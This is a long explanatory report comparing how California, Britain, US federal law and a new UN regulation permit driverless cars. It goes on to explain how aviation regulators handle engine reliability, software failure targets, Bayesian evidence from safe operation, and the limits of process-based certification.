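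## Who permits driverless cars in California, Britain and under United Nations rules

Proving that a driverless car causes no more deaths than human drivers takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving, so whoever permits the car has to rely on other evidence before it goes on the road. American federal law leaves makers to certify their own vehicles, and the states decide who may operate driverless ones. In Britain a government minister will authorise them. A new United Nations regulation gives the decision to national approval authorities, which review the maker's argument that its car is safe.

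| Rules | Who certifies | Main evidence on driving | Number in the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal standards | The maker | None required before sale | None for driving |
| California | Department of Motor Vehicles, plus the Public Utilities Commission for robotaxi services | Test miles and a safety case | 50,000 test miles at each testing phase |
| Britain | Secretary of State for Transport | Principles still in draft | None in the Act |
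| UN regulation | National approval authority | Safety case, audit and tests | No maximum crash rate |

### Self-certification in the United States

The Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards cover brakes, lights, airbags and other equipment. A maker checks and certifies that its own vehicle complies, and can then sell it without waiting for approval. NHTSA, the federal regulator, tests some vehicles after they go on sale and can force a recall if it finds a defect. This works reasonably well for brakes, because the standard specifies a measurable stopping distance. But no federal standard specifies how well a car must drive itself. A maker could truthfully certify a car that ignored red lights, and NHTSA could act only afterwards, by treating the fault as a defect.

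Some standards get in the way of driverless cars because they were written for cars with human drivers. NHTSA's *Technical Translation Research* (2025) examines how 81 standards apply to unusual vehicle designs. In June 2026 the agency proposed to stop requiring a brake pedal in driverless vehicles, and it also wants to stop requiring mirrors, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). Neither change requires a finding about how well the cars drive.

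Until the standards change, a maker whose car lacks the required controls can apply for a two-year exemption. Amazon's Zoox received one in the summer of 2026. Bode (2026) reports that NHTSA is investigating Tesla for putting its Cybercab on the road in Austin without going through that process.

NHTSA has started work on a test of how well driverless cars drive. In the Office of Management and Budget's list of planned rules, the agency acknowledged that there is "no uniform approach" to assessing how safe these cars are, and gave October 2026 as the date for a first request for comments. It wants objective, repeatable tests of particular skills. Jonathan Morrison, who heads the agency, hopes to finish the requirements before President Trump's term ends, and to make them precise enough that a manufacturer "can know with certainty" whether its vehicle passes.

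A test like that would suit self-certification and could catch faults that regulators already know about. Waymo recently recalled thousands of cars and suspended its motorway service after some drove through construction zones at speed, according to Claims Journal. But a maker that knows the test can train for it, and a car that handles 20 published construction layouts may fail on a new one. NHTSA could draw the layouts at random from a large, unpublished set. By the rule of three, 300 passes without a failure would then show a failure rate below 1% across the whole set.

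The SELF DRIVE Act, one of two bills Congress has considered, would require a safety case from each maker and create a national repository of crash and mileage reports, according to PolicySoup's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026). The mileage reports would fill a gap, because researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety could not calculate a crash rate for any of Waymo's rivals without them. But the bill would also limit states' powers, and one of its two sponsors, Debbie Dingell, withdrew and voted against it, as Smart Cities Dive (2026) reported. It passed a House subcommittee by 12 votes to 11 on 10 February 2026, and Bill Sponsor's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026) lists no later action.

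The BUILD America 250 Act, a transport funding bill, would set federal rules for driverless commercial vehicles that cross state lines. A House committee approved it 62 to 2 in May, but Holland & Knight (2026) was unsure whether Congress would agree on rules for other driverless vehicles. Any bill not passed before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

### California's ladder of permits

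California uses staged permission. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted its current rules on 28 April 2026, and describes them in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) as the most comprehensive in the nation. A company that wants to run a robotaxi service goes through four steps:

1. It tests its cars on public roads with a safety driver, who can take over.
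2. After 50,000 miles, it can apply to test them with nobody at the wheel.
3. After another 50,000 miles, it can apply for *deployment*, which means using the cars outside a test programme.
4. To carry paying passengers, it also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission, which has its own requirements for passenger safety.

Heavy trucks, which California used to exclude, must complete 500,000 test miles in each testing phase (Fredly, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). The rules also require a safety case. Reporting and enforcement are stricter for every manufacturer, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). Staff who give the cars remote guidance must hold a driving licence, and those who drive them remotely need a special permit (Sidley, *California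 Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026).

The mileage requirement sets a minimum amount of testing but no maximum crash rate. Waymo's fleet now covers 50,000 miles in a little over two hours. Even a record of no injury crashes over that distance would show only that the cars cause fewer than 60 per million miles. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in San Francisco is 6.71 per million miles. A car with five times that rate would have about a one-in-five chance of completing 50,000 miles without an injury crash.

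The miles with a safety driver are even harder to interpret, because the driver prevents some of the crashes the software would have caused. Testers can count how often the driver takes over, but a cautious driver takes over more often than a relaxed one in the same car. So the first two steps can reveal obviously unfit software, but the DMV has to judge the rest from the safety case.

### How Cruise lost its permits

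Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, had reached the highest stage of California's permit system by August 2023. On the night of 2 October, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street, threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi, and fled. The taxi braked but hit her too. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the taxi tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour before it stopped on top of her. She survived with serious injuries.

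Cruise staff met DMV officials the next day. According to the DMV, the staff showed a video that ended when the car first stopped, and the department learned about the dragging from another government agency. It received the full video ten days after the meeting. Cruise replied that it had played the whole video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, concluded that the staff had meant to rely on the video to show what had happened, and that nobody from Cruise had pointed out the dragging. The firm also concluded that a poor internet connection probably kept some officials from seeing the video properly.

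On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment. Its main stated reasons were that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise kept its permit to test with safety drivers, so in effect the DMV moved it back to the first step. Two days later Cruise halted its driverless service in every other city.

Cruise had also omitted the dragging from a report to NHTSA. In 2024 it agreed to pay the agency $1.5 million, then admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report and paid a $500,000 fine. These sums were tiny for General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise. The suspension did far more damage to Cruise's business. Cruise never ran a paid driverless service again, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024.

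Regulators did not base the suspension on a crash rate, and test miles would almost certainly not have revealed the fault. When Cruise recalled the software in November 2023, it estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, the chance of one happening in 50,000 test miles is 0.05% to 0.5%. Regulators therefore had to learn about the fault from a crash in service, but Cruise had recorded the crash and stood to lose its business if they found out.

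A certifier can rely less on the company by collecting reports from outsiders. Since July 2026, a California law has let police issue a notice to the maker when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule, and the maker must pass the notice on to the DMV. The school district in Austin likewise counted Waymo's failures to stop for buses. However, outsiders see only what happens in public, while the company alone has the sensor records that show what the car detected and why it moved.

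### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, which became law on 20 May 2024, lets the Secretary of State for Transport authorise a vehicle that drives itself safely and legally without a person monitoring it. A company must take responsibility for how each authorised vehicle drives, and anyone who runs vehicles without a responsible person on board needs an operator's licence.

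The Act requires the minister to write a statement of safety principles, which must aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* describes this standard as the existing legal benchmark for human driving. A British driver who falls below it commits the offence of careless driving.

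A careful driver is a stricter standard than the average driver. But courts apply it to one person's driving at one moment, after hearing what happened, while a regulator has to apply it to millions of future journeys. Careful drivers also crash occasionally, and the legal standard does not specify an acceptable crash rate.

The British government published draft safety principles on 17 June 2026 and took comments until 9 September. There are ten, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. They are based on how careful drivers behave. The Department for Transport's *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* lists their five themes, which include anticipating hazards, obeying traffic rules and adapting to road conditions.

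Judging cars by their behaviour instead of by deaths makes good statistical sense. About five people die on British roads for every billion miles driven, so a maker would need about 600 million miles without a death to show that its cars are no worse than average. That is more than twice the distance needed in America, because British roads are safer. Showing that the cars match careful drivers would take even longer. Testers can measure far sooner whether a car slows down near a school or leaves enough room for a cyclist. But nobody knows exactly how much each of these behaviours reduces deaths, so a car could score well on all of them and still have a rare, deadly fault.

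Pitts's *Response to the Statement of Safety Principles for AVs* says that after authorisation, regulators will also use the principles to check vehicles in service and to assess the overall performance of automated vehicles every year. The Act lets the government fine companies and change, suspend or withdraw an authorisation. It also makes it a crime for a company to withhold safety information or give false information, with a heavier penalty if someone is killed or seriously injured as a result. Inspectors appointed under the Act will investigate incidents to learn from them rather than to assign blame. These powers are well suited to a case like Cruise's.

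Britain has not yet tested any of this in practice. An earlier law, from 2018, let the minister list vehicles as automated, but Allchorne, Folan and McCabe (2026) noted in June that the list was still empty. In 2025 the government said it aimed to put the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027.

### The United Nations regulation

The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations approved the first global rules for automated driving on 24 June 2026, in separate votes under two agreements. More than half of the 62 parties to a 1958 agreement voted, all in favour, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Thirteen countries, including the United States, Canada and China, added the same requirements to a 1998 agreement.

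Members of the 1958 agreement, which include the European Union, Japan, South Korea and Britain, recognise one another's approvals, so a car approved in one country can be sold in the others without further checks. Under the 1998 agreement, each country decides whether to write the rules into its own law. A country that decides not to must give its reasons in writing, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

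The 1958 version did not yet bind anyone in early December 2026. After the vote in June, the United Nations (2026) sent it to the parties on 30 July, and it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. If there are still 62 parties, at least 13 would have to object. The forum expects the regulation to take effect in January 2027.

To get approval, a maker must show that its system is at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes the evidence required. The maker needs a *safety management system*, audited by outsiders, with procedures for finding hazards, testing changes and assigning responsibility. It submits a safety case supported by simulation, track tests and road tests. The authority also checks whether the maker has considered enough of the situations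 the car could reasonably meet. After approval, the maker must monitor its cars and report significant safety events.

The Japanese official who co-chaired the drafting group said that the rules depend more on these elements than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria", according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Holzer's *UN Adopts Regulations for Automated Vehicles* calls the driving-skill requirements "manageable". An audit can establish that a maker looks for faults in a sensible way, but it can't establish how many faults remain.

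Makers also have some freedom in defining the careful driver. Under guidance proposed for the regulation, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, they should explain their method, but no single method is preferred. They may compare the car with crash data for a suitable group of drivers, or with a description of good driving. Either option leaves choices that affect the result. For example, excluding every American crash that involved alcohol, distraction or fatigue would give a limit of about 0.51 deaths per 100 million miles, while excluding only those that involved alcohol would give about 0.64. Because approvals are valid across borders, a maker could apply to whichever authority accepts the higher limit.

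The European Union's approval rule comes closer to setting a numerical limit. The 2022 text of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* suggests an indicative limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation for fully automated vehicles, though makers may use another measure if they can justify it. To show directly that its vehicles meet this limit, a maker would need 30 million hours of operation without a death, which would take 100 cars about 34 years of continuous driving. In practice, the figure can only be a target for calculations in a safety case.

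### What a safety case can show

A safety case starts with a main claim, such as "this car poses no unreasonable risk to pedestrians in this city at speeds up to 35 miles per hour", and divides it into smaller claims that someone can check. One might be that the sensors detect a person at 50 metres in the dark, and another that the car stops safely if a sensor fails. Each smaller claim needs its own evidence from tests, simulations or engineering analysis.

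This form of evidence can cover failures that are too rare for testers to count. For example, a reviewer could have asked Cruise what would happen if its car pulled over after a crash while somebody was underneath. Asking would have taken almost no effort, whereas finding the fault by driving would probably have taken at least 10 million miles.

But the argument depends on the quality of its list of hazards, and the maker, who wants the approval, writes that list. Small doubts also add up. If the main claim depends on ten smaller ones and the author is 99% sure of each, the chance that all ten are true could be as low as 90%.

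A safety case has failed badly in Britain before. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the main dangers, partly because the people who prepared it assumed an aircraft with a 30-year record was safe anyway. Carmakers could easily make the same assumption about a car that has driven a few million miles without incident. An authority therefore needs engineers who can challenge a safety case, and the UN regulation cannot guarantee that every country will have them.

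### Numbers for withdrawing permission

None of these regimes sets a maximum crash rate that a car must meet before it is allowed on the road. A new car has driven too few miles to prove that it meets such a limit, so relying on judgement at that stage is defensible. Relying on judgement is harder to defend once a fleet has driven millions of miles, because by then there are enough injury crashes to estimate the rate.

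Suppose California told a company in San Francisco that it would lose its deployment permit if its cars were in 34 or more injury crashes within 5 million miles, about as many as human drivers would have. A fleet half as dangerous as human drivers would have less than one chance in 1,000 of reaching that number by bad luck, while a fleet twice as dangerous would almost certainly reach it. Companies and officials would both know the limit in advance, so officials might be less tempted to excuse a popular service.

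A limit like this would not have stopped Cruise, since the October 2023 crash would have added only one to the count. The DMV would still need the power to suspend a company over a single event. It would also have to check crash reports against police and hospital records, because a company close to the limit would have a strong reason to leave out a crash.

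## Airliners: failures common enough to count and failures too rare to test for

The rules for driverless cars set no maximum crash rate, but aviation regulators have worked with maximum failure rates for decades. One of these rates determines how far a twin-engine airliner may fly from an airport. Engines stop in flight often enough for regulators to count the failures, so regulators have relaxed this restriction step by step as engines improved. Another rule allows a catastrophic failure no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Nobody can test software for that long, so regulators approve it on other evidence.

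### Twinjets far from an airport

A twinjet that loses one engine has to reach a runway on the other. American rules therefore long required twinjets to stay within 60 minutes of an airport, which ruled out many direct ocean routes. In 1985 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began to let airlines fly certain twinjets farther from airports, according to the agency's 2003 proposal to revise the rules. It called the programme ETOPS, short for extended-range operation with two-engine airplanes. The limit rose to 120 minutes, then 180, and later beyond that.

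Each step has its own reliability threshold, a maximum rate of engine shutdowns in flight. The FAA averages the rate over 12 months and over all aircraft worldwide with the same combination of airframe and engine. It counts in engine hours, so a twinjet that flies for one hour adds two. The limit is 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours for 120 minutes, 0.02 for 180 minutes and 0.01 for anything longer. The FAA's *Appendix K* also requires the fleet to have accumulated 250,000 engine hours, though the agency may accept fewer if, for example, the engine has a good record on another aircraft. A maker that meets the 0.05 limit but not yet the 0.02 limit must list repairs that would bring its rate down to 0.02, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the rule.

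The FAA certifies the airline as well as the aircraft. The FAA's *AC 120-42B* (2008), its guidance for airlines, covers maintenance, training and validation flights. Even an airline that wants to extend its diversion limit from 120 to 138 minutes has to train its mechanics, dispatchers and crews in the differences.

If the shutdown rate rises, the makers must send airlines the service information needed to keep the world fleet's rate within the limit, according to a rule reproduced in training material from ARSA (2024), a trade association for aircraft repair firms. Each airline must also monitor its own engines. If their shutdown rate passes a set level, the airline has 30 days to report the causes and its remedies to the FAA. Neither event automatically ends the permission, but the FAA can cut an airline's limit.

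Makers can also seek approval before an engine has built up a service record. The FAA's *AC 33.201-1* says they must then use a design process meant to eliminate the known causes of shutdowns in their earlier engines. The evidence is weaker at first, but airlines add to it as soon as they start flying the aircraft.

### Why counting engine shutdowns worked

At a rate of 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours, a fleet would average 12.5 shutdowns in 250,000 engine hours. At 0.02, it would average five. If an engine's true rate were 0.05, there would be only a 1.5% chance of five or fewer shutdowns in those hours. A hundred twinjets flying ten hours a day accumulate 250,000 engine hours in about four months, so regulators soon find out if an engine is much worse than its maker promised.

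Five shutdowns give a measured rate of 0.02, but the upper confidence bound on the true rate is 0.042, about twice as high. The FAA compares only the measured rate with the limit, which is lenient to the maker. This leniency is defensible because the count continues after approval and a single shutdown seldom hurts anyone.

The accident regulators fear is the loss of both engines. If each engine stops at a rate of *λ* per hour, independently of the other, then one of the two stops at a rate of 2*λ* per flight hour. The chance that the other stops during a diversion of *T* hours is about *λT*, so the rate of losing both is about 2*λ*²*T* per flight hour. The table applies this formula as if the aircraft were always at its greatest permitted distance from an airport.

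| Longest diversion | Maximum shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours | Loss of both engines per billion flight hours |
|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 0.05 | 10 |
| 180 minutes | 0.02 | 2.4 |
| 240 minutes | 0.01 | 0.8 |

Because the rate is squared, halving it allows a diversion four times as long at the same risk. So the FAA could let twinjets fly further while the calculated risk fell. According to Defense Daily, the fleet's rate had fallen to 0.01 by about 2000. That is roughly one shutdown in 6,200 eight-hour flights.

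The multiplication is valid only if the engines stop for separate reasons. In August 2001 an Air Transat A330 leaked fuel over the Atlantic until both engines stopped, then glided to the Azores. Everyone survived, but nobody could have predicted the event from counts of single-engine shutdowns. Mechanics can also make the same mistake on both engines, so the rules restrict doing the same work on both during one maintenance visit.

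As engines improved, other dangers made up more of the risk on remote routes. The final rule, *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (Federal Register, 2007), also considers fuel exhaustion, cargo fires and loss of cabin pressure. Extra engines do not prevent any of these, so the FAA extended its rules to passenger aircraft with three or four engines when they fly more than 180 minutes from an airport (AeroSavvy, 2015).

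### One catastrophe in a billion hours

American and European regulators require catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that nobody expects one during the whole life of an aircraft type. This means at most one per billion flight hours, according to *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022).

Regulators derived the figure from the accident records of earlier airliners. Those aircraft had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in their systems caused about a tenth of those accidents. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, which meant at most one serious accident from system faults per ten million hours. They then guessed that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share of that rate, or one per billion hours.

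The target is less extreme than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and that each aircraft has many critical systems.

Those 1,000 aircraft, each flying nine hours a day, would need about 900 years to build up the three billion failure-free hours that the rule of three requires. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated the testing time for a stricter target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. The first failure would take an average of 1.1 million years to appear with one copy on test, or 114,000 years with ten. They thought that testers could rarely afford more than ten.

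Software faults are present from the start rather than developing through wear, and each one causes a failure only when a particular combination of inputs occurs. A software failure rate therefore measures how often the way the software is used produces those combinations.

Engineers usually repair a fault once they find it, but Butler and Finelli's extrapolations from six programs suggest that reaching the target this way would be impractical. In one program, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one would take 340,000 years. The estimates for the other programs ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

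Progress slows because testers tend to find the frequent faults first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a fault worse than the one it fixed, and the trend will not show this until the software fails again.

Testing is more practical for a system that makes few decisions, because testers can check them much faster than they occur in service. Suppose testers can check one decision in a tenth of a second. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system that makes one decision a day and fails at the target rate would need only 1.3 years of testing on average before its first failure. Flight controls take in ten or more sets of inputs every second, so they make almost a million times as many decisions in the same period. Each decision has to be almost a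 million times more reliable to meet the same target, and testers can't save time in the same way.

### What a clean record predicts

Littlewood and Strigini ask how likely a system is to run for another *t* hours without failing if it has already run for *t*₀ hours without failing. This differs from the question that the rule of three is used to answer.

They use Bayesian inference, which starts with a probability for each possible failure rate (the *prior*) and revises these probabilities using the evidence. Let *λ* be the unknown failure rate per hour, and assume it is constant. The chance of running for *t* hours without a failure is then exp(−*λt*), where exp(*x*) means *e* to the power *x*, and *e* is about 2.718.

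Suppose the tester begins in ignorance and treats every value of *λ* as equally likely. After *t*₀ hours without a failure, each value gets a weight proportional to exp(−*λt*₀), because high rates would probably have caused a failure by then. Multiplying by *t*₀ makes the weights add up to one. The chance of running for another *t* hours is the average of exp(−*λt*) over all rates from zero to infinity, using those weights:

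∫ *t*₀ exp(−*λt*₀) exp(−*λt*) d*λ* = *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

If *t* equals *t*₀, the probability is one half. After a thousand hours without a failure, the chance of another thousand is only 50%, and the chance of another million is about 0.1%. A 50% chance of a billion hours without a failure requires a failure-free test of the same length.

The starting assumption is unrealistic, as Littlewood and Strigini accept, because it treats a thousand failures an hour as being as plausible as none. Another common assumption gives more weight to low failure rates, and makes the chance of running without failure the square root of the same fraction. The system then has even odds of running without failure for a further three times the length of the test, which is still far short of a target a million times as long as the test.

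Stronger prior beliefs can close the gap, but then the conclusion comes nearly all from those beliefs. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an engineer tests a system for 1,000 hours and wants to conclude that it has even odds of running for a million hours. To conclude this, the engineer must have given it about a 46% chance before the test began.

A good record with earlier products gives only limited assurance about the next one. If a method of writing software has met the target in all *n* previous projects, and the engineer started with no knowledge of how reliable the method was, the chance that it succeeds next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), or 92% after ten successes. Engineers also rarely know whether the earlier products met a target of one in a billion.

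### Conservative Bayesian inference

Engineers usually know something about a system they have designed and checked, but few could defend a probability for every possible failure rate. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) helped develop conservative Bayesian inference, which requires engineers to state only what they can defend, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is below some engineering goal. Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least support to the conclusion.

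*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to driverless cars. The assessor wants to show that the death rate per mile is no higher than *p*. The engineers aimed for a lower rate, *ε*, and *θ* is the assessor's confidence, before any road test, that they achieved it. If nobody dies during the test, the worst prior puts a probability of *θ* at exactly *ε* and the rest just above *p*, because a good car and a bad car are hardest to tell apart by a test without deaths when they have these two rates.

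The odds that the car is good start at *θ*/(1 − *θ*). After *n* miles without a death, they have grown by a factor of about exp((*p* − *ε*)*n*). A confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, so the assessor needs

*n* = ln(19(1 − *θ*)/*θ*) / (*p* − *ε*).

Zhao and colleagues set *p* at the American average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and *ε* at a hundredth of that. The figures for 50% and 95% in the table come from the same formula.

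| Prior confidence that the car is 100 times safer than average | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | None |

RAND's figure of 275 million miles, calculated without a prior, is almost the same as the distance needed by an assessor who starts out 50% confident. An assessor who starts at 90% needs a quarter of that distance, and one who starts at 95% needs no road test because they already have the confidence it is meant to provide.

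The goal matters much less than the confidence in it. If the assessor is 90% confident that the car is only five times safer than average, the distance rises from 69 million miles to just 86 million. To justify the 90%, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) suggest in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* counting how many similar systems that passed similar checks later proved free of dangerous faults. They also suggest a simple backup that stops the car and uses no machine learning, so that engineers can verify it by established methods. But a backup helps only if it recognises the danger, and Bishop and colleagues (2022) warn that dangers on the road can be subtle.

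Even with this method, the airliner target would take too long to test. Suppose an assessor is already 90% confident that flight software fails less than once in 100 billion hours, and wants 95% confidence that it fails less than once in a billion hours. The formula still requires 755 million hours without a failure, which would take the fleet of 1,000 aircraft about 230 years.

### When the record has a failure or the conditions change

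With the same 90% prior, an assessor would need 69 million miles without a death to show that a car is no deadlier than average, but about 1.6 billion miles if there had been one death. The classical method would require 435 million miles with one death.

This is because the worst prior has changed. The assessor said that the car was probably at least 100 times safer than average, which leaves open that it is almost perfect. Zhao and colleagues allow a rate as low as one death in a million billion miles. A death in such a car would be so unlikely that, if one happens, it is strong evidence that the car is dangerous instead. If the assessor could rule out any rate below one death per 100 billion miles, the requirement would fall to about 710 million miles, but that lower limit would also have to be justified. Waymo's record, with at least one fatal crash in 271.3 million miles, would fall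 well short of the requirement under this method, unless the assessor excluded the crash because a human driver caused it.

A conservative calculation can also be too optimistic if the data lack detail. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines software that decides whether to intervene in a car's driving. The software can fail by braking for no reason or by not braking for a real danger. If the log records a failure but not its type, an analyst might treat all failures alike and assume this is cautious. In one of the paper's examples, after about 900 billion correct decisions and one failure, an analysis that distinguishes the two types requires about 1,000 times as many further correct decisions to restore confidence as one that doesn't, and with weaker prior knowledge no number is enough.

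They also tested the assumption that each decision is independent of the last. If that assumption might be false, a longer clean record raises confidence at first but eventually lowers it. A very long run without failures may mean the software is good, but it may also mean conditions have stayed easy.

A record also loses value when conditions change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a car that has driven safely in winter and will now drive in summer. In its example, an assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous, and 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure are worth only about 120 summer ones. Further winter driving adds less and less, and could never make up for the 10% doubt about summer.

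### Certifying the process

Western aviation regulators accept evidence that the maker developed its software with great discipline, chiefly by following a standard called DO-178C, instead of requiring statistical proof that the software meets the billion-hour target. According to an earlier version of the standard, no existing method of estimating the probability of software errors was trustworthy enough for this purpose. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the current version has a similar statement.

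The standard is strictest for software whose failure could destroy the aircraft. Engineers must trace every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. They must also show that the tests exercise every part of the code, including each condition that can change a decision. Someone other than the programmer must do much of the checking. This process finds many faults, but nobody knows how often the software that passes it will fail. The billion-hour figure is a design goal, and the certifier decides whether the maker has followed the process.

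Bishop and colleagues (2022) report that British nuclear regulators want a safety argument for software to contain not only evidence of good development but also independent checks, including statistical tests. The regulators can ask for this because they demand less reliability from each system. Littlewood and Strigini cite guidelines under which no one may claim that safety software fails less than once in every 10,000 times a reactor needs it. By the rule of three, testers can support a claim of one failure in 10,000 if the software works in 30,000 realistic emergencies. Separate safety systems have to provide the rest of the protection. The limit on twinjets similarly kept them close enough to an airport that they did not need perfect engines.

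The certification process can fail, however. The Boeing 737 MAX had passed certification, but two of the airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after software reacted to false readings from a sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down. Regulators grounded the aircraft only after the second crash.

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, cite that aircraft and propose including the chance of such mistakes in the estimate of risk. Suppose a claim of one accident in a billion flights has a 99% chance of being true, and that the risk could be as high as one in 1,000 if it is false. The risk on the next flight is then at most

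0.99 × 0.000000001 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00001,

or one in 100,000. Nearly all of this comes from the 1% doubt, so proving a claim of one in a trillion would not help. More doubt makes the result much worse. Strigini (2025) gave an example in which 10% of newly certified types crash once in 100 flights, and the bound rises to about one in 1,000. These are invented worst cases, but they show why the first flights of a new type deserve caution even when its paperwork is excellent.

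Safe flights then reduce the doubt. In another example from the same 2024 paper, an assessor is 80% confident that a system fails at most once in 100,000 flights. The assessor can put the risk on the next flight at one in 10,000 only after 1,000 flights without an accident. Granting permission in stages limits the danger in the meantime. Bishop and colleagues (2022) describe how to choose the size of each stage by calculating how long a fleet can operate with, say, a 90% chance of no accident. For an assessor with no prior evidence, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a ninth of the time the fleet has already operated safely. An assessor with good prior evidence can justify a longer stage.

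### Programs that fail together

Designers can also protect an aircraft by having several teams write the same program separately and using the majority result. If three programs each fail once in a million runs, and they fail independently, two or more fail together about three times in a trillion runs. Butler and Finelli show that at one run per second, this is about one failure in 100 million hours. Testers can measure a failure rate of one in a million runs, so majority voting seems to make the impossible test unnecessary.

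John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption of independence in 1986. Students at two American universities, working separately, wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification. The researchers ran every version on a million inputs, and on average a version failed on 0.07% of them. Two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 170 expected if they had failed independently at that rate. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, and Butler and Finelli report that other experiments confirmed the result.

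Programmers may share misunderstandings, but Littlewood and Strigini explain that even without these, the versions would fail together more often than if their failures were independent, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, and each version fails on a tenth of those and never on the rest. Each version then fails on one input in 1,000, so if failures were independent, a given pair would fail together on one input in a million. Instead, both fail on one in 100 hard inputs, or one in 10,000 inputs overall. That is 100 times as often, although neither team influenced the other.

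The experiments showed that several versions are still more reliable than one, but the gain was far smaller than multiplying their failure rates would suggest. Nobody can measure that gain at the level of reliability that airliners need. If each version failed once in 100,000 hours and the failures were independent, a given pair would fail together once in ten billion hours, but the true figure might be once in ten million. Even then, testers who ran the programs for 100 years would have more than a 90% chance of seeing no joint failure.

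The calculation for twinjets has the same problem. Treating most mechanical failures as independent is reasonable, because the two engines have separate parts and wear in one does not cause wear in the other. Treating failures caused by a design fault as independent is much less reasonable, because both engines share the design.

### Learned components and flights with fewer pilots

Software that learns from data is harder to certify by examining how it was developed. Testers can run every line of a neural network's code without finding out which runways it will fail to recognise, because its behaviour depends on numbers set during training. Bishop and colleagues (2022) argue that machine learning also undermines the established ways of checking driverless cars' software against its requirements.

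The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is developing an alternative called *learning assurance*. The developer defines the conditions in which the system will operate, shows that the training and test data represent them, and measures performance on data the system has not seen. In its 2024 guidance, EASA covers AI that assists people or works in a team with them, and leaves more independent systems for later. The agency published its first proposal for rules on AI in aviation in November 2025 and took comments until February 2026.

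This approach makes the operational profile a central part of certification, which is an improvement on tracing lines of code. But direct tests still can't show that a system meets the billion-hour target. If a network found the runway in all 30,000 of a set of varied and independent landing approaches, testers could conclude that it misses fewer than one in 10,000. Something else on the aircraft would have to catch nearly all the remaining misses, and a second network trained on similar pictures might well miss the same runways in the same conditions, such as fog.

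EASA has also examined whether airliners could fly with fewer pilots. Under one proposal, a single pilot would control the aircraft during the cruise while the other rested. Research for EASA, published in June 2025, concluded that with present cockpits nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that such flights would be as safe as today's two-pilot operations. The agency has since concentrated on technology that would help two pilots.

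Part of this question can be tested. Aviation doctors have long used a limit of about 1% a year for the risk that a pilot suddenly becomes incapacitated, which is roughly one chance in a million per hour. To keep the resulting accidents to one per billion hours, whatever takes over from the pilot must fail in no more than about one in 1,100 such emergencies. About 3,400 realistic trials without a failure would show this with 95% confidence, and they could be run in a simulator.

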